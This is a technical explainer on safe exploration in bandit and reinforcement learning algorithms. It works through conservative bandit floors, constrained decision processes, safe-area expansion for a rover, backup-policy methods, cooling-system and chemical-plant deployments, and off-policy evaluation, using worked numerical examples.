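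That ceiling depends on $\delta$, however. Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, point out that researchers usually set $\delta$ to $1/T$, which makes the ceiling grow with the logarithm of $T$ again. Their method has no $\delta$, because it guarantees with certainty that the reward actually received stays at or above the floor. It checks whether the total reward would still meet the floor if the next trial earned nothing. This requires a baseline that earns a known amount every time, as a bank deposit does, so it can't work for the old lesson, which any student might fail.

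Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, tested a version of Conservative UCB that checked its budget using the true expected rewards instead of lower estimates. It had almost the same regret as the ordinary rule with no floor. This suggests that the floor itself added little regret in that test, and that most of the extra regret came from not knowing how much budget there was.

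In the two-lesson example, too, the margin allows for noisier results than pass or fail, so a margin half as wide would give the same guarantee. In the idealised run, this change alone cuts the number of students who get the old lesson from about 740 to about 140, and the passes forgone from 150 to 28. A school that wants a strict floor should check whether its margin is wider than necessary before it gives up on learning quickly.

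Garcelon and colleagues made two changes. Their system estimates its total past reward from the rewards it received, with a single margin for the total, instead of giving every past trial a pessimistic value. When the most promising option fails the budget check, the system looks for another promising option that passes before returning to the baseline. In a test with ten pass-or-fail options and a permitted loss of 5%, the two changes together cut regret by more than 51% on the problem, out of 70, where they helped least.

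They also considered a manager who checks the total only periodically. If the school checked after every hundred students, the system could give the new lesson to the first ten and the old one to the next ninety. Even if all ten failed, the hundred students would have 45 expected passes, exactly the minimum. The results would arrive much sooner, and later students would benefit. But the first ten students would again bear the risk, and they may be the people the minimum was supposed to protect.

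### A floor for each student

A floor on the total doesn't protect any particular student. If only 10% of students pass with the new lesson, student 10 has a one-in-ten chance of passing instead of one in two, exactly as if there were no floor. The nine earlier students make it possible to run this trial without falling below the floor, but that doesn't improve student 10's chances. The floor limits how many students get the new lesson and how soon, but not how bad the lesson may be for any one of them.

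The stage-wise rule of Moradipari and colleagues applies to each decision separately, so any margin built up with earlier students doesn't count. It still allows each student a one-in-ten chance of getting the new lesson. About as many students get it as under the floor on the total, but every student faces the same risk before the draw, and student 1 may be the first to try it.

As results come in, students begin to lose more passes under the stage-wise rule than under the floor on the total. Suppose 70% of students pass with the new lesson, and the system always gives it with the highest chance the rule permits. With the original wide margins, about 2,000 students get the old lesson before the system can give the new one to everybody, and they forgo roughly 400 passes. Under the floor on the total, the figures are about 740 students and 150 passes. Good results under a total floor build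 up a surplus that allows more trials, while under the stage-wise rule they only raise the chance of getting the new lesson in the next lottery.

Moradipari and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need a lottery, because its actions can vary gradually. An action might be a list of quantities, such as minutes of video and number of exercises, and the expected reward is a weighted sum of those quantities, with unknown weights. The system tracks which sets of weights fit the data so far, and it counts an action as safe only if the action's expected reward meets the floor under all of them. Until it has enough data, the system makes small random changes to the baseline. After that, it chooses the most promising safe action.

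The system can learn the weights from these small changes and use them to predict the effect of large ones. Moradipari and colleagues prove that it needs such near-baseline actions only about $\log T$ times, compared with a bound of about $\sqrt{T}$ in an earlier proof for the same kind of floor. The regret is of the same order as without a floor. But the result relies heavily on the weighted-sum assumption. If ten extra minutes of video help but sixty bore everyone, predictions based on small changes will be wrong for large ones.

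*Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) studies a network of learning systems that share what they find and try to maximise their collective reward, while each has to stay near its own baseline in every round. If each system served a different school, good results at one school couldn't make up for bad results at another.

Lin and Moothedath (2026) go further in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* and assume that related tasks depend on a few common factors. For example, a hundred schools might each describe their lessons with 100 features, of which only two combinations matter. In a cautious first phase, every school adds small random changes to its baseline, and the system pools the results to find the common factors. It then chooses whatever looks best for each school. If the first phase produced enough data, these choices also meet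 the floor with high probability.

Lin and Moothedath give a regret of order $\sqrt{rMT}$ for $M$ tasks with $T$ rounds each, $d$ features and $r$ common factors, compared with $Md\sqrt{T}$ for solving the tasks separately. For a hundred schools with 100 features and two factors, their regret is about 700 times smaller. That overstates the benefit, because the formula treats the overall strength of the tasks as a constant. If each new school's lessons matter as much as the others', this strength grows with $\sqrt{M}$, and the regret is closer to $d$, or 100, times smaller.

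Even a factor of 100 would be valuable, since each school would need far fewer students in the cautious phase. The proof also assumes that the features of the chosen actions vary randomly, following a bell curve, which Lin and Moothedath admit is restrictive once the system stops choosing at random. In their experiments on artificial data and film ratings, their method met the guaranteed minimum and outperformed the methods they compared it with.

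### Floors for longer sequences of decisions

In full reinforcement learning, even defining the floor is harder. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, rule out promising that the rewards actually received will never fall below a set share of what the baseline would have received. This may seem the most natural promise, but no system can keep it, because even the best policy sometimes has bad luck. If two groups of ten students both take the old lesson, there is about a 41% chance that the first group gets less than 90% of the second group's passes. The promise would need an allowance for chance that grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the permitted shortfall would keep getting larger.

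Using expected rewards removes the luck but creates other problems. A policy's long-run average reward is a poor guide to its first few weeks. An average over every way the learning process might have gone would be fairer, but the system sees only one of them and can't estimate the rest accurately. Garcelon and colleagues use a narrower comparison, which requires the expected total reward of the sequence of policies the system has actually used to be at least $1-\alpha$ times the baseline's from the same starting point.

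The budget is also harder to rebuild in a longer process. In a bandit problem, each use of the baseline adds to the budget, but in a longer process, earlier exploration may have led to a situation where the baseline does badly too. If a health app tries sending many more reminders and the user mutes it, going back to the usual schedule won't help much because the user no longer sees them. The system therefore has to be more careful about leaving the baseline.

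Before trying a new policy, Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm pessimistically estimates what the policy will earn over the next stretch, and it uses the baseline if the estimate is too low. The number of steps that need the baseline may grow with $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is now the total number of steps, but total regret still grows at the same rate as without the floor. Garcelon and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated stockroom over 70,000 steps, with a baseline that earned about 94% of the best possible average. The algorithm always met the floor, while the version without this constraint often violated it during the first 15,000 steps.

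The proof assumes that the system can get from any situation to any other, whatever policy it follows, so it doesn't cover crashes or other permanent failures. The problem is easier if each episode starts over, as when a new student begins a course. The baseline then rebuilds the budget reliably, and the number of episodes that need the baseline grows only with the logarithm of $T$.

A floor on total reward still lets the system give one student a terrible course after many ordinary ones. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) instead requires every episode to have an expected reward no more than $\kappa$ below the baseline's, so a surplus from earlier episodes can't offset a later shortfall. At each step, its algorithm, StepMix, follows either the baseline or a more exploratory policy, with probabilities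 chosen so that even a pessimistic estimate of the whole episode's reward meets the floor. As the estimates improve, it follows the exploratory policy more often. If the school has no written baseline, the system can learn one from enough records of past practice.

With $S$ situations, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and $T$ episodes, the regret of StepMix is of order

$$\sqrt{H^3SAT} + \frac{H^3SA\,\Delta_0}{\kappa^2}$$

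where $\Delta_0$ is again the gap between the baseline and the best policy. The first term is the best possible without any floor, so this penalty is additive too. Halving the permitted loss makes it four times as large.

When the guarantee covers only total reward, the smallest possible penalty has $\kappa(\kappa+\Delta_0)$ in place of $\kappa^2$. The two differ by a factor of $1+\Delta_0/\kappa$, which Li and colleagues describe as a small constant. But the factor is 11 if the existing policy falls short of the best one by ten times the permitted loss. Nobody has shown whether protecting each episode requires a penalty that much larger, since the proof of the smallest possible penalty covers only guarantees on total reward.

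Li and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to walk without being damaged. Their floor alone doesn't guarantee this, because it too applies only to expected reward.

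## Learning on equipment where one failure cannot be undone

Under a safety floor, good results can offset bad ones, and a school can carry on after a failed trial, but a robot that breaks a leg can't, however many good steps it took beforehand. The broken robot also stops learning because it produces no more data, so it can't make up the loss. The average risk per trial can be misleading too, because small risks accumulate. If each trial has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the machine, it has only about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand trials.

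Two-legged robots fall very often while learning to walk. In *STRIDE*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) trained simulated versions of two commercial humanoids to walk forward at half a metre per second. The robots learned to do this after about 13 minutes of movement and about 440 falls, or roughly one fall every two seconds. Without the method's two main components, stiffer joints and a way of learning about both legs from each step, the average was over 2,000 falls. In successful runs, 99% of falls came before the robot could walk, so learning faster also meant falling less. On a real robot, every fall wears down the hardware, and somebody has to stand the robot up again.

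### Why penalties come too late

A constrained Markov decision process, or constrained decision process for short, keeps the safety limit separate from the reward. It consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the situation, a reward and a measure of safety. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, write the task as

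$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(s_t)\ge h \ \text{ at every step } t$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, $g$ measures safety and $h$ is the lowest acceptable value of $g$. The number $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and gives later rewards less weight. In a cooling plant, $r$ could be the electricity saved and $g$ the gap between the hottest server's temperature and its limit. Saving more electricity can't make up for an overheated server, because $g$ is not part of the sum. This is a hard constraint. Another common version limits the expected total cost of an episode, so it still works like a budget.

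Engineers often put the limit into the reward instead, for example by subtracting 100 points whenever a server overheats. Ordinary learning methods then work unchanged, but the system finds out what earns a penalty only by incurring it. *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on data-centre cooling, points out that the system has to experience enough unsafe states before it learns to prevent them. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points makes each overheating count for more but doesn't prevent the first one. Bohlinger and Peters's reward included a penalty for falling, and their robots still fell hundreds of times. Methods that adjust the penalty automatically have the same weakness, because they raise it after the system has exceeded the limit.

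In the cooling paper's alternative, the system first imitates past safe operation, then checks each new action against a model of how the room heats up. If the model predicts overheating, the system changes the action just enough to avoid it. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), this combination greatly reduced temperature violations compared with penalties and still saved substantial power.

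### Extending a safe area step by step

A system without such records can start in a small area known to be safe and extend it gradually. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause worked out this approach for sequences of decisions in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016). In September 2026, Murali and colleagues published CoLSAFE-MDP, a version that needs much less computation.

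Their example is a Mars rover that must stay off slopes steeper than 29°. It moves on a grid of 40 by 40 cells and can measure the ground only where it stands, with some error. If steepness is height gained divided by distance travelled, the limit is about 0.55. The rover explores as follows:

1. It starts in cells that its operators already know to be safe.
2. It estimates each cell's steepness by averaging the measurements taken in and near that cell, and it adds a margin for error.
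3. It certifies neighbouring cells by assuming that steepness changes by at most a known amount $L$ from one cell to the next. In the paper's experiments $L$ is 0.08. If the rover is confident that its own cell's steepness is at most 0.40, the next cell's is at most 0.48 and the following one's at most 0.56. The first of these passes and the second just fails.
4. It adds a cell to the safe area only if it can get there and back through safe cells.
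5. It looks for safe cells that border on ground that may be safe but isn't certified yet. It drives to the one with the widest margin and measures there. If the cell that just passed turns out to have a steepness of at most 0.42, the cell beyond it passes at 0.50.
6. It repeats this until the margins are small enough everywhere in the safe area. Then it starts looking for valuable samples, without leaving that area.

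Part of the margin comes from measurement error and shrinks as the rover collects more data. The rest never shrinks. It comes from averaging over nearby ground, which may be flatter or steeper, and is 0.08 with the paper's settings. Even with unlimited measurements and exact estimates, the rover could certify ground only up to a steepness of about 0.47, or 25°. It would avoid all ground between 25° and 29°, although that ground is safe.

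Murali and colleagues prove that the exploration ends after at most

$$t^* \le D\,|\mathcal{S}|\,N$$

moves. Here $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of cells, $N$ is the number of measurements that make a cell's margin small enough, and $D$ is the longest trip between two safe cells by the shortest route. The rover never needs to choose the same cell as its target more than $N$ times, and each trip takes at most $D$ moves. On an open grid of this size, $D$ is 78. Ten measurements reduce the margin to about 0.15, so the bound is 78 × 1,600 × 10, or about 1.2 million moves. The rover should need far fewer in practice, since each measurement also provides information about nearby cells.

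The algorithm keeps the rover on safe ground throughout with probability at least $1-\delta$. Murali and colleagues set $\delta$ to 5%, which seems high for an owner with only one rover. Reducing it to 0.1% would widen the margin after ten measurements from only 0.146 to 0.155, so there is little reason to accept the higher risk.

A bigger worry is the assumption that the operators know $L$, a safe starting area and exactly where each move will take the rover. If there is a cliff edge between two cells, the steepness may change by more than 0.08 and the rover may certify a dangerous cell. The rover may also end up in a cell it never certified if its wheels slip on sand.

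In a simulation with real Martian terrain, where a sixth of the cells were unsafe, the algorithm never broke the limit, while an older method broke it once. The new algorithm's final policy earned an average reward of 0.981, compared with 0.567 for the older one, and exploration took 0.8 seconds of computing time instead of 10.7. The paper also lists 1,979 certified states, nearly three times as many as for the older method, but the grid has only 1,600 cells, so that figure is either an error or a count of something else.

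Murali and colleagues' algorithm saves computation, but they acknowledge that it needs more exploration steps than the older method. That trade-off suits a rover with a weak processor, though it suits a robot less well if every movement wears out its joints.

### Good ground on the far side of a ridge

Suppose the rover starts in a valley where samples are worth 0.6 per step, and a plateau where they are worth 0.9 lies beyond a 31° ridge. Unless there is a way around the ridge, neither the rover nor any other system that keeps to the slope limit will ever reach the plateau. Turchetta and colleagues note that the unsafe states around a safe area limit how far that area can grow.

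Murali and colleagues prove that their final policy is close to the best one within the safe area. The rover could therefore have almost no regret by this standard and still lose 0.3 per step compared with a rover on the plateau. That adds up to 300 after 1,000 steps and 30,000 after 100,000. Unlike the extra loss under a safety floor, this loss keeps growing as long as the rover runs.

Even if the ridge were at 26°, which is safe to cross, the permanent margin would prevent the rover from certifying the route. An engineer who is unsure how quickly the ground can change will also choose a high value for $L$, which puts more safe ground out of reach.

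The two-lesson course is an extreme case. If the school banned any lesson with a pass rate below 54%, it could never certify lesson B, however good B was, because it can learn nothing about B from the results of lesson A. A rover can drive to the edge of the safe area and measure, but the school has no equivalent step. Permanently giving up a better option may be acceptable for a rover that nobody can repair, but it is much harder to justify for a lesson that a student can retake.

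### A cautious policy in reserve

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, a method that starts with a safe policy instead of a safe area. This cautious policy comes from a simulator or stored records. A second policy explores, and the cautious one takes over when the risk becomes too high.

The limit applies to the expected total cost of an episode. Before each action, the system checks whether

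$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q(s_t,a_t) < d$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the cost so far and $d$ is the budget for the episode. $Q$ is a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the system takes action $a_t$ now and follows the cautious policy from then on. If the sum is below the budget, the system takes the action. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over.

For example, suppose a car may cause 5 points of collision damage per episode and has already caused 1. Its model predicts 2 more points if it drives through a narrow gap and cautiously after that, and it adds 3 for uncertainty about how the car handles there. The total is 6, so the cautious policy takes over. If more driving data later reduces the allowance for uncertainty from 3 to 1, the total is 4 and the car can drive through the gap. (This ignores the discount factor $\gamma$.)

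SOOPER measures uncertainty by training several neural networks to predict what the car will do next and checking how much their predictions differ. The exploring policy practises inside this learned model, where crashes do no damage, and gets a bonus for going where the predictions differ. Without the bonus, it might never collect the data needed to show that a better route is safe. A practice run ends as soon as the cautious policy would have to take over, and the exploring policy is then credited with a low estimate of the reward that cautious driving would bring from that point. It therefore learns to avoid a takeover whenever it can do better on its own.

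Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER stays within the budget in every episode. They also prove that its total regret, measured against the best policy that the budget allows, grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Many earlier methods with similar guarantees first explored without regard to reward, so they could perform very badly while exploring.

This guarantee is stronger than the rover's on learning but weaker on safety. A limit on expected cost still allows an occasional crash, and Wendl and colleagues leave limits on particular situations to future work. The guarantee also depends on the cautious policy being safe, which is hard to confirm if the policy comes from an imperfect simulator.

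In five simulated tasks where the machine behaved differently from the one used to train the cautious policy, SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout and performed at least as well as any other method that did. The figures compared with the budget are averages over 128 runs, so some individual runs may have gone over.

The team then tested SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car, which the laboratory would have lost in a bad crash. The car had to get past three tyres to reach a goal, with 60 decisions a second. In five repetitions, it ended up with roughly twice the cautious policy's reward, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. SOOPER also improved on a cautious policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps, or about ten minutes of driving.

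Starting from the cautious policy also speeds up learning. In a simulated navigation task with a smaller target than before, systems that used the policy only as a backup and learned everything else from scratch failed to master the task within 200 episodes. SOOPER did much better by starting from that policy.

Wendl and colleagues also varied the weight that SOOPER gives to uncertainty when it predicts safety costs. The task was to swing up a pole on a moving cart while keeping the cart on a marked stretch of track. More pessimism kept the cart within its limit more reliably but somewhat reduced performance. A pessimistic system hands over to the cautious policy earlier, so it gets less data from unfamiliar situations, where it has most to learn. The loss was small in this test, which suggests that some extra caution is worthwhile if the machine is expensive.

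A medium exploration bonus worked best. The system found too little new safe behaviour with a small bonus and spent too much time exploring with a large one. The size of the bonus mattered less the longer training lasted.

### Robots, cooling systems and a chemical plant

Engineers can also make failures harmless. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Trains Robot*, hung a small humanoid from a robot arm by four elastic ropes while it practised on a treadmill. If the humanoid tipped too far or pulled too hard on the ropes, the arm lifted it up and practice resumed. The arm gradually reduced its support until it was carrying almost none of the humanoid's weight. The humanoid had learned to walk in simulation, and 20 minutes of real practice doubled its speed. It also learned from scratch to swing on the ropes in 15 minutes.

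The ropes make the robot's world ergodic, in the sense Moldovan and Abbeel require, because the robot can recover from any fall. The system can therefore try risky movements and learn from them. The humanoid weighs 3.4 kg and costs less than $6,000, so a failure would have cost the laboratory fairly little. Hu and colleagues expect the method to work with full-sized humanoids, since some industrial arms can handle 600 kg, but they tested only the small one.

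*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that learned to control cooling on the server floor of a large Google data centre by changing fan speeds and water valves at random for three hours. The researchers kept each setting within a range that past operation suggested was safe. They also limited how much it could change every 30 seconds, because sudden changes can wear out the equipment. A serious mistake could have damaged Google's servers or slowed the work running on them.

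The three hours of exploration produced a better controller than a week of stored records did. Under comparable temperature and pressure conditions, the controller trained on the exploration data had an average cost of 110, compared with 118 for the one trained on the records. A third controller, which learned for three hours without deliberate exploration, had a cost of 140. Lazic and colleagues ran each controller for only about a day, but the one that had explored had the lowest cost at every combination of water temperature and server load they compared.

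*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that kept learning while it cooled occupied buildings. One site was a university, and the other had shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The system ran for three months at each site, alternating daily with the existing controller. It could always obey the 59 limits on its actions, but it could only try to predict whether later sensor readings would stay within another 24 limits. Every five minutes it evaluated 100,000 permitted actions, discarded those that might break a sensor limit under a pessimistic forecast, and chose from the rest.

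The reinforcement learning controller used 9% less energy than the existing controller at one site and 13% less at the other. It sometimes broke the sensor limits, about as often as the existing controller did. Luo and colleagues considered it impossible to guarantee that future readings would stay within limits. The system learned slowly because it collected only about 300 data points a day, yet the building managers expected it to match the existing controller within a few weeks. A failure could have left residents and patients in overheated rooms, while the energy savings went to whoever paid the bill. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* counts these as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

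Other operators avoid learning on live equipment. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) cites the risks of overheating and failing to meet service requirements as reasons for training in a simulator. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy entirely on stored data. In 2,000 hours of tests at a commercial data centre, it saved 14–21% of the cooling energy without breaking any limits. Zhan and colleagues built a separate test site with 22 servers to compare it fully with other methods, because no safety violation is acceptable in a commercial data centre.

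The Japanese company ENEOS Materials was similarly careful with a distillation column at one of its chemical plants. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the supplier, Yokogawa, the reinforcement learning system trained in a simulator. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted. The system controlled the valves directly only after those six months, within fixed limits and with the plant's alarms and automatic safety systems still active.

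In early 2022 the control system ran for 35 days without anyone having to take over, and Yokogawa (2023) announced its official adoption after almost a year of field testing. It has now run for more than four years and uses about 40% less steam than manual control did. An accident could have injured workers and damaged the plant. The six months of review delayed the steam savings, but ENEOS itself bore that cost.

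## Ways to reduce exploration on real users

ENEOS could train its control system in a simulator because engineers understand distillation columns well. Nobody understands students or patients that well, so training on simulated people is riskier. Designers can also test a new policy on stored records, start from earlier users' results, or avoid deliberate exploration altogether. Each method reduces exploration on current users, but sometimes only because earlier people already went through the early mistakes.

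### Simulated users

To train a tutoring system in simulation, a designer writes a program that imitates students, based on theories of learning, past records or both. The system teaches thousands of these simulated students before real students get the resulting policy. Bassen and colleagues, among others, have used simulated students.

How well the method works depends on the simulator's accuracy. Suppose the simulated pass rate is within 5 percentage points of the real one for every possible policy. The policy that does best in simulation then has a real pass rate within 10 points of the best possible, because the simulator may overestimate that policy's pass rate by 5 points and underestimate the best policy's by 5. But the designer can't check that the simulator is this accurate for every policy without trying the policies on real students.

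In the two-lesson course, lesson A passes 60% of students. If the simulator predicts a 70% pass rate for lesson B but the real rate is 40%, a policy fixed after simulation gives B to all 1,000 students, and 200 fewer of them pass. Trying B on fifty real students would have meant ten fewer passes. A simulator can also leave out something important. If simulated students never quit, the system may learn to set long, hard exercises that drive real students away.

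According to Gazi and colleagues, the Gran Turismo program succeeded partly because its simulator was very accurate and the rules of the game don't change much from race to race. Its makers also trained it against varied opponents so it could cope with different driving styles. A school could likewise train its system on several kinds of simulated student, but this helps only if real students resemble at least one of them.

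Artificial data can make predictions more accurate without improving decisions. Gao, Yang and Chi (2024), in *Get a Head Start*, used the records of 1,148 past students to choose among four policies for a university's probability tutor. They trained a neural network to generate artificial student records and added these to the real ones. This halved the lowest error among the standard methods for predicting students' results, but most of those methods still chose the same inferior policy.

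A simulator based on records also depends on the students who supplied them. If some of those students got poor lessons, the simulator spares later students partly because earlier ones were taught badly. If the simulator is wrong, the first real students taught by a system trained on it can get poor lessons too.

### Testing a policy on stored records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would do from the results of an old one. For a single decision per person, *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) gives the standard formula:

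$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{p_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is past student $i$'s result, $a_i$ is the lesson that student got, and $p_i$ is the probability with which the old policy chose it. The new policy would choose the same lesson for a student with features $x_i$ with probability $\pi(a_i\mid x_i)$. The importance weight, $\pi(a_i\mid x_i)/p_i$, gives a result more weight if the new policy would choose that lesson for such a student more often than the old policy did.

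Suppose the school gave lesson B to a random tenth of 1,000 past students and lesson A to the rest. Of the 900 who took A, 540 passed, as did 70 of the 100 who took B. For a policy that gives everyone B, each student who took B gets a weight of 1/0.1, or 10, and the others get zero. The estimated pass rate is 10 × 70 / 1,000, or 70%. For a policy that gives each lesson to half the students, the weights are 5 for B and about 0.56 for A, and the estimate is 65%.

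These estimates are noisy when the old policy rarely chose the option being evaluated. Each student who passed with lesson B moves the first estimate by one percentage point. That estimate has a standard error of about 8 points, compared with 1.4 points if all 1,000 students had taken B.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turned this kind of estimate into a test for releasing a policy:

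1. Set aside a fifth of the records for the search and keep the other four-fifths for the test.
2. Use the first part to find the most promising policy.
3. Use the second part to calculate a lower bound on that policy's expected reward.
4. Release the policy if the bound is at least as high as the baseline. Otherwise report "No Solution Found" and keep the existing policy.

The chance of releasing a policy worse than the baseline is at most $\delta$, which was 5% in the paper's experiments. Selecting and testing the policy on separate records matters because a search through many policies will often find one that looks good by luck. If the same records were used for both, that luck would also inflate the test result.

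Of the 1,000 records above, 800 are available for the test. If the results match the true pass rates, the lower bound for lesson B is about 55% under a bell-curve approximation. This is below lesson A's 60%, so the school keeps A even though B is 10 points better. It would need about 2,200 records to release B. A stricter version of the test, which doesn't assume a bell curve, would need about 8,400.

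About 220 of the 2,200 students took lesson B. If B had been the 40% lesson, they would have lost 44 expected passes, compared with 10 in the simple trial of fifty. Later students don't face this risk because many earlier students already took it. To choose between just two lessons, the school could use the pass rate among students who took B, and about 60 of them would be enough. Importance weights are more useful for policies that treat different students differently or make several decisions in a row.

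### Why long episodes make the estimate unreliable

With several decisions per person, the weight is a product over all $H$ steps:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_b$ is the old policy and $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$. Suppose the old policy chose at random in the earlier course with two choices at each of twelve steps, where one student in 4,096 gets any particular sequence, and the new policy always follows one sequence. With 1,000 records, there is a 78% chance that nobody followed it, and then the estimated pass rate is zero. If one student did and passed, that student gets a weight of 4,096, and the estimated pass rate is 410%.

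The strict test caps very large values, so a single lucky record can't lead to a release. But in this example it would almost always keep the old policy, which is safe for the next students but allows almost no learning.

Small differences between policies also compound over many decisions. A health app might make 100 yes-or-no decisions for each person, with the old policy choosing at random and the new one choosing the better-looking option 60% of the time. Each decision multiplies the average squared weight by 1.04, so after 100 decisions it is about 50. The records of 1,000 people under the old policy then contain roughly as much information about the new policy as those of 20 people who had used it.

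In tests on simpler problems, Thomas and colleagues' method needed far fewer records. In a standard simulation of driving an underpowered car up a hill, the strict test found a better policy after 900 episodes. A looser test, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, needed as few as 50. The methods wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time, below the permitted 5%.

Another approach limits which policies the algorithm can choose, rather than testing the one it chooses. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) describes an algorithm that copies the old policy wherever the records contain too few examples. If the minimum is 50 and only ten beginners have taken lesson B, beginners will keep getting B as often as before. The drawback is that if teachers rarely used a good option, the new policy will rarely use it too.

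All these guarantees concern an average over everyone. In the study by Gao and colleagues, the policy that the standard methods chose beat the experts' policy on average but had a negative effect on two groups of weaker students. When the researchers chose a policy for each group separately, both groups improved. Each group had at most four students on each side of the comparison, so this is weak evidence of the size of the harm, but it shows how an average can hide it. To make the comparison, the researchers had to randomly assign 140 real students to the four policies.

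### Learning over successive deployments

A system can also start with a policy trained on earlier users and then keep learning cautiously. Gazi and colleagues describe a repeating cycle in which the system learns while it serves one group of people. Researchers then analyse the data, revise the system, and deploy it with a warm start for the next group.

Cautious systems often use a simpler model or combine data from many users. Both make early decisions less erratic because the system has less to learn from each person. Both also introduce bias. A simple model may be unable to represent the best policy, however much data it gets, and combining data pulls everyone's treatment towards what suits the average person. Later users therefore bear some of the loss that early users would have borne.

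A warm start can also reduce how much a safety floor slows learning. If earlier results show that a new lesson works fairly well, each trial uses less of the budget. SOOPER, the method tested on the remote-controlled race car, similarly relied on a cautious policy prepared in advance. But these benefits depend on the new users resembling the earlier ones.

The users of HeartSteps, an app that encourages people to be more active, changed considerably between deployments. Gazi and colleagues report that the first deployment was for sedentary adults in the American Midwest, the second and third were for adults with high blood pressure in the Northwest, and the fourth was for adults with obesity in the Southwest. Phones, sensors and habits also change within a few years. If the designers add a new kind of message, the old records contain no results for it, so the system has to learn its effects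 from the first people who receive it.

Old results can make the early loss worse. Suppose 200 students at one school took lesson B and 140 of them passed. A second school, where A passes 60% of students, adds these records to its own and always uses the lesson with the higher pass rate so far. If B passes only 40% of students at the second school, about 100 of them take it before its combined pass rate falls to 60% and the school switches to A. About 20 fewer of them are expected to pass than if they had all taken A, which is twice the loss in the trial of fifty without earlier records.

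The school could give each old record a tenth of the weight of a new one. It would then drop B after about 10 students. But if B does pass 70% of students there too, four failures in a row at the start would make the school drop it, compared with 34 if the old records had full weight. The designer has to decide how much to trust the old records before knowing whether the new students are different.

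In clinical trials, researchers often have to fix the whole learning procedure in advance. Gazi and colleagues point out that changing it during a deployment can invalidate the results. If the warm start is badly wrong, participants may have to rely on the system's own learning to correct it, since a redesign has to wait for the next group.

Thomas and colleagues also proposed repeating their test, with each newly approved policy collecting data for the next round. In the car task, splitting 200 episodes across several rounds worked better than using them all in one, because better policies produced more useful data. Their guarantee assumes that the users and their responses stay the same, and it is only approximate if they change.

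The risk of a mistake also adds up over the rounds. The original paper put the chance of ever approving a policy worse than the baseline at no more than $2\delta$. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to $k\delta$ for $k$ rounds. With $\delta$ at 5%, ten rounds could carry a risk of up to 50%, and at twenty rounds the bound reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. To keep the total risk at 5% over ten rounds, $\delta$ must be 0.5%, which requires about 60% more test data per round in the strict version of the two-lesson example. The users of each approved policy bear part of this risk, and their results make later releases safer.

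### Never exploring on purpose

A greedy algorithm always chooses the option that looks best for the current person. Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit*, note that deliberate exploration may be repugnant when it means giving a patient a drug that doctors believe is inferior. They also warn that failing to explore can be unfair, because the system may never correct a mistaken belief about some people.

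The greedy algorithm can fail badly when users don't differ from one another. Suppose 50% of students pass with one new lesson and 70% with another, and the system tries each lesson on one student. There is a 15% chance that the student with the weaker lesson passes and the other fails. The stronger lesson then has a pass rate of zero, and the system never tries it again. The remaining 998 of 1,000 students lose about 200 expected passes. Weighted by its 15% probability, this outcome alone adds about 30 passes to the expected loss, while the total expected loss from a trial of fifty students per lesson is about 13.

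Variety among users can prevent this. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, studied two options whose expected rewards are different weighted sums of a person's features. They proved that the greedy algorithm's regret grows only with $\log T$, the best possible rate, if the features are varied enough. (They also assume that the features are bounded and that the two options are nearly equal for only a few people.) Their condition on variety is

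$$\lambda_{\min}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[XX^{\top}\,\mathbf{1}\{X^{\top}u\ge 0\}\big]\Big)\ \ge\ \lambda_0 > 0 \qquad \text{for every } u$$

where $X$ is the list of a person's features and $u$ describes any way the system might divide people between the two options. The smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}$, measures how much the people on one side of the division vary in the direction in which they vary least. However wrong the current estimates are, each option must therefore still go to a varied group of people.

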